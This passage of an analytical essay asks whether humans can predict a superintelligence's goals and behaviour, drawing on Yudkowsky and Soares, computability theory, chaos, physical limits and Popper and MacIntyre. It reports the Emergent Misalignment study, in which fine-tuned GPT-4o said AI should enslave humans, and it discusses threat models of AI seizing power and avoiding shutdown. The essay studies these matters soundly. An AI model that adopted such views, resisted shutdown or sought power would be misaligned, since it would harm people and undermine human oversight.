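In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predict that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They consider this an easy prediction, even though nobody can predict how a superintelligence would defeat humanity or exactly what it would want. They compare it to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which anyone can do without knowing where each molecule will go.

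They argue that training selects a machine for its behavior, and that many different goals could produce the same good behavior in training. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate high-calorie food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. An observer who knew only what evolution selected for would not have predicted that. They argue that a machine's goals would be similarly strange, and that almost no strange goal is best served by keeping people alive. People also use resources that the machine could use for something else.

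So our ignorance of the goals is the argument's reason for confidence about the outcome. This reasoning works for ice because nearly all arrangements of the molecules are melted ones, and physics gives good reasons to treat the arrangements as about equally likely. Nobody has comparable reasons to treat possible goals as about equally likely. Gallow's and Thorstad's objections both apply here, though neither was written about the book.

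In a 2025 review, the philosopher William MacAskill criticized the comparison with evolution because developers can put a system in many unusual situations and retrain it when they dislike the result, whereas evolution was not aimed at making people behave well in unfamiliar environments. Thorstad adds what seems to me the most serious criticism, that a goal can be wrong without being catastrophic. A machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it would cause extinction only if it cared so little about people that its other goals outweighed that concern.

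The book's answer to the point about testing is that all the tests happen before the machine is powerful enough to win. Developers would need their methods to work the first time in a situation they couldn't safely test, and a failure would leave nobody to correct it. This is a good reason not to trust the tests completely, but it doesn't establish that the goals will be bad. It therefore supports calling the outcome dangerously uncertain, but not calling it easy to predict.

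### Can anyone predict the goals?

All these forecasts would be much firmer if people could tell from a machine's training what it will want. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay by Turner, argues that a machine generally will not want whatever earned it reward, because reward changes the machine during training without necessarily making it care about reward. Turner has since said that his own paper on power-seeking mistakenly assumed otherwise.

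Thorstad is more hopeful about language models because they already understand human morality well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and explained why.

An experiment on the same model shows that such an answer guarantees little. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to programming requests with insecure code and not mentioning the security holes. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including that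 AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the change. What the models learned seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

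Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans, even though they study such systems and were judging a small change to a familiar model.

Within about four months, though, researchers at OpenAI had found that a pattern of activity inside the model, which they associated with a "toxic persona", helped to control the effect. They could also reverse the effect by training on a few hundred harmless examples. Another group produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, in some cases getting misaligned answers 40 percent of the time. They found it even in models with only half a billion adjustable parameters, tiny by current standards. Vinge's stronger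 claim would require that researchers couldn't understand the effect even afterwards, but here they only failed to predict it.

The experiment is a limited test of whether people can predict a machine's goals. If one of a model's answers is that AI should enslave humans and the next is decent, the model may not have a goal in the sense Bostrom's argument requires. The experiment is still evidence that people can't yet reliably predict how a change in training will alter a model's character.

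### Which forecasts survive

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that forecasters need to know a machine's goal more exactly as the machine becomes more capable. Suppose the goal includes only nine of the ten things people care about. A weak machine will improve those nine a little and probably leave the tenth alone, but a strong one will find ways to get more of the nine by sacrificing the tenth. In chess, a wider gap in skill makes the winner more certain, but here it also means that a small mistake about the goal causes a larger error in the forecast.

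If a machine's goals are completely unknown, few predictions about it hold. People can expect a capable planner to take near-absolute power if doing so is easy and certain to work, and to avoid shutdown if it can do so without giving up anything it cares about. They can't infer from this what happens to humans. They also can't safely predict Bostrom's colonization wave, since a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, one of Gallow's examples, has no use for other galaxies.

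Knowing even one feature of a machine's goal can help a great deal. The most useful feature is whether the goal has a limit. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a good forecast is that the machine will expand and use every available resource, and this forecast hardly depends on what the machine is making. If the goal is a limited number of paperclips, people can predict that the machine will reach that number, but not what it will do to make sure.

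Outcomes are hardest to predict when a machine has mixed goals, which is probably also the most realistic case. Imagine a machine that values each paperclip equally and dislikes harming people as much as it would like a trillion extra paperclips. People could watch it behave well for years, but it will harm them once doing so would gain it more than a trillion paperclips. A similar machine whose interest in paperclips levels off below that point would never do so. To predict what a machine will do, forecasters would have to know how it weighs its goals against each other at stakes nobody has yet observed, and they can't learn this from a list of its goals.

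## What do physics and the theory of computation settle in advance?

Some forecasts don't depend on a machine's goals, because any machine would have to obey the laws of physics and none could solve problems that have been proven unsolvable by computer. Some writers on superintelligence cite theorems about what programs cannot compute as evidence that nobody will be able to predict an advanced AI. Others cite limits on what any machine can do as evidence that people can already rule out some futures, however intelligent machines become.

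### Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy mentions two results of the first kind as background to his proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence exactly. One is Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no method can decide, for every program, whether the program will show a particular behavior, such as producing a specific output. The only exceptions are trivial behaviors, which either all programs show or none do.

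The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever:

1. Suppose that someone has written such a checker.
2. Use it to build a contrary program. This program reads the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program would stop if it were given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever. If the answer is no, it stops.
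3. Give the contrary program its own text. Whatever the checker answers, the contrary program does the opposite, so the checker is wrong and cannot exist.

If someone had a checker that could tell whether any program will ever print the word "attack", they could use it to solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. They could take any program, delete its printing instructions, and add a final line that prints "attack". The new program would print the word exactly when the original program stops. The same argument rules out a checker for any other non-trivial behavior.

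This rules out a single method that is right about every program, but individual programs can still be predictable. A program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print "attack". Engineers can also prove things about much more complicated programs, especially if they write them with a proof in mind. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, follows its specification.

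Yampolskiy also quotes the researchers Rahwan and Cebrian, who write that Turing and Alonzo Church showed that nobody can ensure certain properties of an algorithm without running it. But for some programs, a proof makes running them unnecessary. Running a program also isn't always enough, because one that hasn't printed "attack" after a year might still print it the next day.

Rice's theorem also applies to programs regardless of how intelligent they are, and it would limit a superintelligence trying to predict other programs too. Vinge's claim requires smarter programs to be harder to predict than stupid ones, and the theorem gives no reason to think they are.

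The theorem also applies to physical systems that can act as computers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of mathematical results by an AI system, lists a result on universal computation in fluid flows. No general method can answer every question about the long-term future of such flows, though people can still predict simpler things, such as which way water will run through a pipe.

### Computational irreducibility

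The other result Yampolskiy mentions comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. You can calculate where a clock's hands will be in a million hours without going through the hours in between. A "computationally irreducible" process has no such shortcut, so working out its state after a million steps takes about as much computation as the steps themselves. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that nobody can predict the complex behavior of programs without running them.

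Wolfram studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change color in steps. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next color depends only on its current color and its two neighbors' colors. Those three cells can be colored in eight ways, and a rule assigns a next color for each way, so there are 2^8, or 256, rules. Under rule 128, a cell will be black only if it and both its neighbors are black now, so every black block loses one cell at each end per step. A block 1,000 cells wide disappears after 500 steps. Rule 110 is just as short to write down, but it can simulate any computer, and there is no general shortcut for predicting its behavior.

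In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether such systems become predictable if the forecaster gives up some detail. They grouped neighboring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that worked on the blocks alone. Running the original rule and then replacing the blocks had to give exactly the same result as replacing the blocks first and then running the new rule. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 original rules, but didn't know whether they had failed with the other 16 for some deep reason or had only lacked computing power.

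Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but a forecaster can still predict some of their features. If you divide the row into blocks of three cells and count a block as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128. You can then predict exactly how the large black areas will shrink, though not the fine pattern around them. Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible, however, so there may always have been a shortcut for predicting it.

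Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and the easy forecast they found for it contains almost no information. The sequence white, black, white, black, white can be present at the start, but rule 110 never produces it, so one can predict with certainty that it won't appear later. They call this predictable, but add "however trivial". In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description if you discard enough detail.

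Coarse-grained prediction is useful when the large-scale features that remain predictable are the ones people care about, but enough blurring may leave nothing worth predicting. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office room with about 10^25 air molecules, each on a chaotic path that nobody could predict beyond a few collisions. The people in the room care about the temperature and pressure, which are easy to predict. Nobody has shown that human survival after a singularity would be predictable in the way the room's temperature is, and it may instead be unpredictable, like the path of one molecule.

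### Twelve bounces

Chaos can prevent prediction even when the rules are simple and known. In the pinball example from AI Impacts, the fivefold growth in error follows from the geometry of the table. The table has three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimeters and at least 5 centimeters from the next, and the ball bounces perfectly and never slows down.

Suppose that the ball is a tiny distance d away from where you think it is. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a part of the surface whose angle differs by at least d/R from the one you expected. The bounce doubles that difference in the ball's direction. By the time the ball has traveled the distance L to the next disk, your error has grown to at least

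(2L/R) × d = 5d.

An initial error the width of an atom, about 10^(−10) meters, grows by a factor of 5^12 over 12 bounces, to about 2.4 centimeters. A ball that you expect to hit the center of a disk could then miss it completely. Measuring the ball's initial position more precisely wouldn't help, because by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle its velocity would become less certain, and the forecast would fail after about as many bounces.

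Greater precision also buys surprisingly little before reaching that limit. Someone who can place the ball to within a millimeter can predict about two bounces. Placing it ten million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, adds only ten more. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the general formula for how long a forecast of a chaotic system lasts:

T = (1/λ) × log(δ/(Cε)).

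Here ε is the error at the start, δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, λ measures how fast errors grow, and C is a constant. Because ε is inside the logarithm, the forecaster has to multiply the precision by the same factor for each equal extension of the forecast. A superintelligence with better cameras would predict a few more bounces than we can before it also had to guess.

Ganguly also argues that no agent can compute its own prediction horizon in every environment, because doing so would require solving Turing's halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this argument rules out only a method that works in every case. It is still possible to calculate the horizon in particular cases, as AI Impacts did for the pinball table with a little trigonometry.

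So people can predict that a superintelligence will not foresee the thirteenth bounce, but they can't infer from this that it will be bad at pinball. Professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which mostly keeps it away from places where its motion is chaotic. Similarly, a superintelligence that couldn't predict whether it would rain on a given day next year could still build a roof. When it avoids chaos in this way, the outcome also becomes easier for everyone else to predict.

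### Futures that physics excludes

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, used limits to defend prediction in his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he called it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody can make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He counted judgments of probability as predictions. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was clearly much more likely than the reverse. A forecaster only needs grounds for giving some futures a higher probability than others, and can start by ruling out impossible ones.

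Nielsen's first example was signaling faster than light. According to Einstein's special relativity, anyone who could do this could also send messages into the past. Nielsen concluded that such signaling is very likely impossible, even for a dominant AI. This limit lets us make numerical forecasts. Light takes about three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars when they are closest, so if a mind had parts on both planets, one part would have to wait at least six minutes for an answer from the other.

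Another example is that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Two quantum states A and B can be combined into a third, A + B. If a machine turns A into two copies, AA, and B into BB, then it must turn A + B into AA + BB, because quantum mechanics is linear. But two copies of A + B would be (A + B)(A + B), or AA + AB + BA + BB, which is a different state. Physicists had known the facts behind this proof since the 1920s, but only noticed the result in 1982. Nielsen thought existing theories probably contain more limits like this that nobody has worked out yet.

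One consequence is that even a superintelligent eavesdropper can't secretly copy a message sent in suitable quantum states. But the theorem doesn't rule out other ways of learning what the message says, such as bribing the recipient.

Nielsen's last example was Succinct Circuit Value, a problem that gives a short description of an enormous circuit and asks for the circuit's output. Computer scientists have proved that the time an ordinary computer needs for the hardest cases grows exponentially with the length of the description. In 1998 they had not proved that the problem is intractable for quantum computers, although Nielsen wrote that they had. They knew that an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer using a moderate amount of memory. The problem would therefore be intractable for quantum computers if some problems that take exponential time also need more than a moderate amount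 of memory. Most computer scientists believed that such problems exist, but nobody had proved it.

### Proved limits and believed limits

The difference between a proof and a widespread belief became important in 2026. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about n^2 steps. Mathematicians believed for millennia that no method was faster, until a 23-year-old student found one in 1960 (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*). In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method that takes about n log n steps, which most experts thought was the limit.

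The same number of steps seemed to be the minimum for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Medical scanners and mobile phones compute it with the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm from 1965. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated algorithms that do both tasks in fewer than n log n steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) described this as breaking a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

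Anyone who had listed n log n among the things a superintelligence could never beat would have been wrong, because the new multiplication method takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2^(−182). Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, remarks that most of the other astonishing results in the release "were at least supposed to be true", whereas this one was not. Even for numbers with as many digits as there are atoms in the observable universe, the method saves less than one part in 10^50 of the steps, leaving constant factors aside. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, says that the new Fourier method is faster "in some VERY theoretical sense", and neither method will speed up everyday computing.

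On November 24, OpenAI replaced the old belief about the Fourier transform with a proof. The proof concerns linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two numbers already available (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). It shows that transforming n samples takes about n times the square root of log n steps. This many steps are enough, up to an arbitrarily small extra power of log n, and no linear circuit can manage with fewer. Lean has checked both halves of the proof. For a million samples, the standard method takes about 20 steps per sample and the best possible one about 4.5, so the gain is at most four- or fivefold, again leaving constant factors aside.

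The old limit had been proved only under extra assumptions. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that n log n steps are necessary if none of the weights is larger than one in absolute value. That theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the new circuits because they use larger weights. The November theorem has conditions too, since it counts only the weighted sums and not the time a real computer spends moving data. A forecaster who relies on a proved limit has to check that the proof's assumptions hold for the machine in question.

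Experts also expected some things to be possible that turned out to be impossible. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^3 steps by the obvious method, and many researchers were sure that the best methods would get arbitrarily close to n^2. Aaronson reports in the post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that OpenAI proved the best possible exponent to be exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two tables with a thousand rows each would then take about 5.6 million steps instead of the million that people had hoped for.

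Other beliefs held up. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved a conjecture from the 1970s that a certain formula, the permanent, has no efficient circuit made of additions and multiplications. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this as long considered a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open question about the limits of computers. But AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which researchers had based many other supposed limits. Expert opinion about what computers can't do is still evidence, but the results of 2026 show that it can be wrong.

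### The best possible agent

One limit applies to intelligence itself. AIXI is an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper on superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues call it the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. It starts with every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. After each observation, it drops the environments that don't fit and adjusts the weights of the rest. It then chooses the actions that would bring the most long-run reward, averaged over the remaining environments.

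Suppose AIXI has seen a lamp shine for nine days. One program, 10 bits long, keeps the lamp on forever. Another program, 15 bits long, switches it off after the tenth day. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI considers the first program 2^5, or 32, times as likely as the second. If the lamp is dark on day eleven, AIXI discards the first program.

Hutter and Shane Legg turned this idea into a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is

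Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ),

where the sum covers all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, and V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect there. No agent can score higher than AIXI. It also learns from data as efficiently as any agent can, in the sense that its way of forecasting makes the fewest errors on average.

Even AIXI can be wrong. On the tenth day it would confidently predict that the lamp will stay on, but the lamp might go out. AIXI is best only on average, so a specialist can beat it in the specialist's field. In its original form, the possibilities it considers also don't include a world with another AIXI in it, because no program can generate one. Nobody can build AIXI for the same reason. Some of the programs it would have to consider never finish running, and Turing showed that no method can identify them all.

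The theory of AIXI establishes that any intelligence, however great, needs evidence. But real machines could only approximate AIXI, and the theory doesn't specify how close they could get with the computing power that will exist, so the limit it sets is too loose to be much of a guide to what a superintelligence could do. We also can't use it to predict what a superintelligence would want, because someone has to specify the reward before AIXI can do anything.

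### How much the limits leave open

Genewein and colleagues list the main limits on a superintelligence in a table. The physical limits include the speed of light, the minimum energy needed for computing, and the maximum amount of information that fits into a given space. A superintelligence would also have to wait for experiments it couldn't simulate accurately, spend time and energy on building things, and work with imprecise measurements. Finally, it would face the limits of logic and computation.

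Many of these limits are so far beyond current technology that they hardly constrain anything. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10^(−21) joules, so one joule can erase up to about 3 × 10^20 bits. Today's AI chips perform a few trillion arithmetic operations per joule. Even if each operation erases several thousand bits, physics would allow chips thousands of times more efficient than these.

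Limits from the theory of computation are often loose for a different reason. Genewein and colleagues point out that they usually concern the worst case, while approximate solutions often work well in practice. For example, a delivery company can use a good route through a thousand towns even if it isn't the shortest. The limit on experiments probably matters more. A superintelligence that couldn't simulate the human body well enough would have to wait twenty years to learn whether a drug prevents dementia over that period.

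The table comes with a warning that it doesn't easily settle whether a superintelligence could achieve feats such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. Politics and daily life are even further from what the theorems cover. Nielsen admitted that the limits he had listed were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

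Physical limits are therefore a good reason not to take Vinge's opaque wall literally, since people can be nearly certain that no signal will travel faster than light even after greater-than-human intelligence arrives. But the limits in the table don't settle whether people will govern themselves or a machine will kill them all, because both outcomes are consistent with every one of them.

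## Can anyone forecast an idea that nobody has had yet?

Physics leaves the political future open, and what people discover in the meantime will help to decide it. Someone in 1900 trying to foresee the wars of 1950 would have needed to know about nuclear fission, which nobody had yet thought of. The philosopher Karl Popper built this difficulty into an argument that nobody can predict the course of history. He published it in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), and aimed it at "historicists", his name for thinkers such as Karl Marx who believed they had found the laws by which societies develop. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, quotes its five steps, which run roughly as follows:

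1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails, because it aimed at such a theory.

Popper found the second step convincing in itself. If knowledge grows, he wrote, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He admitted that this did not prove the point, but said he had a formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. He thought the same was true of a society of predictors working together.

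The difficulty is in predicting one's own future ideas. A teacher can predict what a class will know by June because the teacher already knows it. A superintelligence might likewise predict decades of human science and still be unable to predict its own discoveries.

Popper also claimed less than his third step suggests. He immediately allowed that economists can sometimes predict what will happen under given conditions. McDonough gives the example of predicting that, after a precisely specified tax cut, the economy will probably grow by 2 to 3 percent over the next year, barring catastrophes. Popper was arguing against forecasts of whole epochs, such as Marx's prediction that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough points out that Marx's own books added to human knowledge in a way his theory had not allowed for, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and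 address them.

### Objections to Popper

*Popper and the Course of History*, a Mises Wire article from a free-market institute with no sympathy for Marx, mainly objects that Popper made his second step true by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it yet. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they are bound to miss some exam questions because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but the students might still know all the answers.

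A defender of Popper can easily supply the missing premise. People have always discovered things that nobody anticipated, and the article itself accepts that they probably will again. But that premise comes from experience, so Popper was wrong to say that he had refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons".

McDonough objects that "knowledge" means human knowledge in the first step of the argument but only scientific knowledge in the second. He is defending Oswald Spengler, a German writer who thought that cultures grow and die like organisms and that people can sense their destiny by intuition. McDonough imagines a woman called Mary who keeps wrecking her relationships just before the wedding. A psychiatrist helps her understand why, but this new knowledge, though real, doesn't stop her from doing it again a year later.

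This does little to show that anyone can sense the destiny of a culture, and McDonough says he does not need to show that. But Mary's case exposes a gap between Popper's second and third steps. An unforeseen discovery makes a forecast wrong only if it can change the thing being forecast. Thomas Malthus's prediction of mass starvation failed because people learned to grow more food. But almost nothing that people might learn before 2090 could change whether the Moon eclipses the Sun that year.

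The reviewer in *Historical Laws* (1959) thought Popper's arguments against historicism were ultimately political, though an argument with a political purpose can still be sound. *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (Lagerspetz, 2004) defends Popper against some of his critics but concludes that his argument rests on a weak historicism of its own. This criticism has some merit, because Popper's first step is a general claim about what drives history.

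### MacIntyre's wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credited to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and another asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then stops, aghast, realizing that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it. MacIntyre argued that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that to say what a wheel is "just is to invent it".

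MacIntyre limited the argument to radically new concepts and to predictions made for good reasons. His examples of radically new concepts include quantum mechanics, Greek tragedy and Martin Luther's doctrine of salvation by faith alone. A flying machine does not count, because anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two ideas. He thought Jules Verne's writing about submarines and aircraft was mere foretelling, without good reasons behind it.

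The wheel is an awkward example. According to Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, people did not invent it until about 3500 BC, when they were already casting metal alloys and building sailboats. A rolling cylinder is easy to imagine, but attaching a stable platform to one is hard. MacIntyre's speaker mentions a rim, spokes and a hub but only "perhaps an axle", so he may have left out the difficult part. He could have predicted a wheel in outline and left others to work out how to make it useful.

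A more serious problem is that people can predict an invention without saying what it is. The Stone Age forecaster could have said, "One day someone will find a way for one person to move a load that now takes ten." That prediction doesn't mention the wheel, and it might have come true through boats, sledges or tame oxen instead.

MacIntyre came close to this point when discussing whether people can predict their own decisions. He imagines a chess player who always makes the same endgame moves as his identical twin, and who learns that his twin faced his current position yesterday. The player can now predict that he will make the same move as his twin, but not whether he will move the knight or the bishop. He can predict his move under one description but not under another. Similarly, a forecaster who cannot describe how an invention will work may still be able to describe what it will do.

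MacIntyre's second argument was that logic rules out a program that predicts which unproved statements mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. He based this on Alonzo Church's proof that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a rich enough branch of mathematics, whether it has a proof. But Church's theorem, like Rice's, excludes only a method that works in every case, and MacIntyre's program would have to identify only some of the provable statements. Long before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, mathematicians were fairly confident that it was true and that someone would eventually prove it, although they couldn't say what the proof would look like.

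### Objections to MacIntyre

MacIntyre had argued in an earlier paper, *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social events lack, so any attempt at it in the social sciences must fail. Morrison rejected this position in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (1972), pointing out that it would mean there could be no social science at all. By the time of *After Virtue*, MacIntyre held that social scientists do make real discoveries, but that these are generalizations with exceptions rather than laws.

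Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but traced the unpredictability of many human events to the way people interpret themselves. For example, people can't fight a war of national liberation before they think of themselves as a nation. If Taylor is right, a new idea can change not only what people are able to build but also what kinds of events occur, including kinds that earlier forecasters had no words for.

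The philosopher Lee McIntyre is more optimistic. In *McIntyre on MacIntyre* (2010), a reply to a later paper of MacIntyre's, he argued that social life sometimes looks messy only because people have described it badly, and that a better description can reveal a predictable pattern. His example is an experiment in which shoppers could taste jams at a booth in a grocery store. Of those who visited a booth with 24 jams, 3 percent later used a coupon to buy one, compared with 30 percent when the booth had six. The researchers needed no information about the shoppers' upbringing, class or culture to find this. But later experiments often failed to find the same effect, so it is closer to MacIntyre's generalizations with exceptions than to a law.

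### What a device will do, and when

People can predict an invention without knowing how to build it. Mises Wire gives the example of television, which people were predicting at the start of the twentieth century. The idea had already appeared in 1878, when the magazine *Punch* printed a cartoon in which a couple in London use a wide screen above the mantelpiece to watch their daughter play a ball game in Ceylon, and talk to her by telephone. John Logie Baird first demonstrated a working television to scientists in 1926.

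The cartoonist was joking, but people had good reasons to take the idea seriously. The telephone already turned sound into an electric current and back, and scientists knew that light changes how well selenium conducts electricity. If MacIntyre replies that television, like the flying machine, only combined existing ideas, and he sets aside every such combination, his argument leaves a great deal of technology open to prediction.

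Radically new concepts are harder to forecast. In a lecture in 1900, the physicist Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over the physics of his day. One was the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. The other was that the accepted theory wrongly predicted how molecules share out heat energy. Special relativity resolved the first problem and quantum theory the second. Kelvin had found where physics needed new ideas without having the ideas himself, and nobody in his audience could have predicted that quantum theory would lead to the transistor.

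Forecasts that something will never happen are especially risky. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard, who later recalled that experts who declared something impossible had always irritated him, read about the speech in a newspaper. Soon afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two, those two can set off two more atoms, then four, and 80 doublings are enough for about 10^24 atoms. Szilard did not know which element would behave this way. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942.

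Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Most of the particles in his experiments missed their targets, so the process used far more energy than it released. But to say that nobody will ever get power from atoms, a forecaster has to rule out every method that anyone might think of, including methods that depend on concepts nobody has yet. The opposite forecast needs only one method to work. H. G. Wells had made that forecast in his novel about atomic bombs, *The World Set Free* (1914), which Szilard read the year before Rutherford's speech. Wells got the mechanism wrong, since his bombs go on exploding for days, but he was right that such weapons could destroy cities. Popper's argument therefore counts more heavily against a forecast of "never" than against a forecast of "someday", unless the forecaster can prove that the event is impossible.

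People can sometimes predict performance and cost by extending a trend. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He predicted that it would rise from about 64 to about 65,000 by 1975, and that the cost of each component would fall. The industry came close, using manufacturing methods that had not been invented when he wrote. In 1975 Moore revised the pace to a doubling every two years. A trend like this can slow or stop without warning, particularly if nobody knows what causes it.

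The date of a single invention is much harder to predict, even for the inventor. Wilbur Wright later admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. They flew in 1903. Wilbur didn't know how quickly he would solve the remaining problems. Neither Popper's argument nor MacIntyre's explains his mistake, because he already had the concept of an aeroplane.

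### A faster supply of surprises

Good asked who he was to guess what principles ultraintelligent machines would devise. The same limit already applies to human inventions, since nobody in 1900 could have guessed the principles of the transistor. MacIntyre insisted that people can explain an invention after the event even though they could not have predicted it. Whether some ideas would remain beyond human understanding even then is a separate question.

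What superhuman intelligence would probably change is how often new concepts arrive. Suppose that discoveries able to upset a certain forecast come at random, at an average rate of r per year. The chance that none comes within t years is

P = e^(−rt),

which falls to one half after about 0.69/r years. If such a discovery comes once every 20 years on average, the forecast has an even chance of surviving for about 14 years. If AI makes these discoveries ten times as frequent, that falls to about 17 months.

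The rate might also keep rising, as it would in an intelligence explosion. If it starts at one discovery every 20 years and doubles every year, the forecast has an even chance of failing within about three years and five months. These rates are invented, and real discoveries are not independent, since one often leads to the next. But any steep rise in the rate would bring the prediction horizon closer.

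It would do so more for some forecasts than for others, because r counts only the discoveries that matter to a given forecast. The value of r is close to zero for the claim that a message takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, and would stay there even if science sped up a thousandfold. It is already high for a forecast of which jobs people will still do in ten years. Better forecasting tools would help, and AI systems might supply them, but Popper's argument implies that even the machine making the discoveries could not predict them all.

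## Are there ideas that humans could never understand?

Nobody in 1900 could have predicted quantum theory, but universities now teach it to undergraduates. Vinge expected a superhuman mind's discoveries to be different, because he thought we might be like goldfish compared to posthumans. A goldfish doesn't come to understand television, even after years in the same room as one. If the comparison holds, people wouldn't understand a singularity even in hindsight.

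### The goldfish

Hanson objected in 1998 that this puts all minds on a single scale of intelligence and assumes that none can understand another much higher up. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they can't grasp anything abstract, whereas humans can, and also have a general language in which they can describe almost anything, including minds unlike their own. If so, humans differ from goldfish in kind, and there is no reason to expect a similar difference between humans and more intelligent minds.

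A pocket calculator and a laptop differ in a similar way. Extra keys make the calculator slightly more useful, but a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough memory and time. Hanson accepted that the best account of future minds might need concepts nobody has yet, but he saw no reason why someone couldn't explain them to us. He pointed out how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought.

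Vinge couldn't refute this. His reasons for doubting it relied partly on comparing superhuman minds to networks of computers, and he attached a short essay from 1996 to illustrate one "possible flavor of unknowability". The essay starts with bacteria, which pass genes to one another even across species, and companies, which merge and split. Vinge imagined billions of linked machines doing the same with their minds. They would join into one enormous self to work on a hard problem and split into smaller selves, some perhaps human-sized, for other tasks. Those that lost a competition would mostly be absorbed and carry on as part of something else.

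In such a world, the idea of a lasting self, on which people base promises, property and punishment, would be of little use. But Vinge described that world in a few pages of ordinary English, and readers can follow him. His essay supports the milder version of his claim better than it supports the goldfish comparison. Hanson accepted the milder version and also granted that more advanced technologies might allow styles of thinking radically different from ours.

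Hanson's objection is incomplete, because the fact that humans crossed one threshold when they acquired language doesn't show that there are no more to cross. We might be unable to describe any further threshold, just as a goldfish could not have described the one between itself and us.

### Minds with built-in limits

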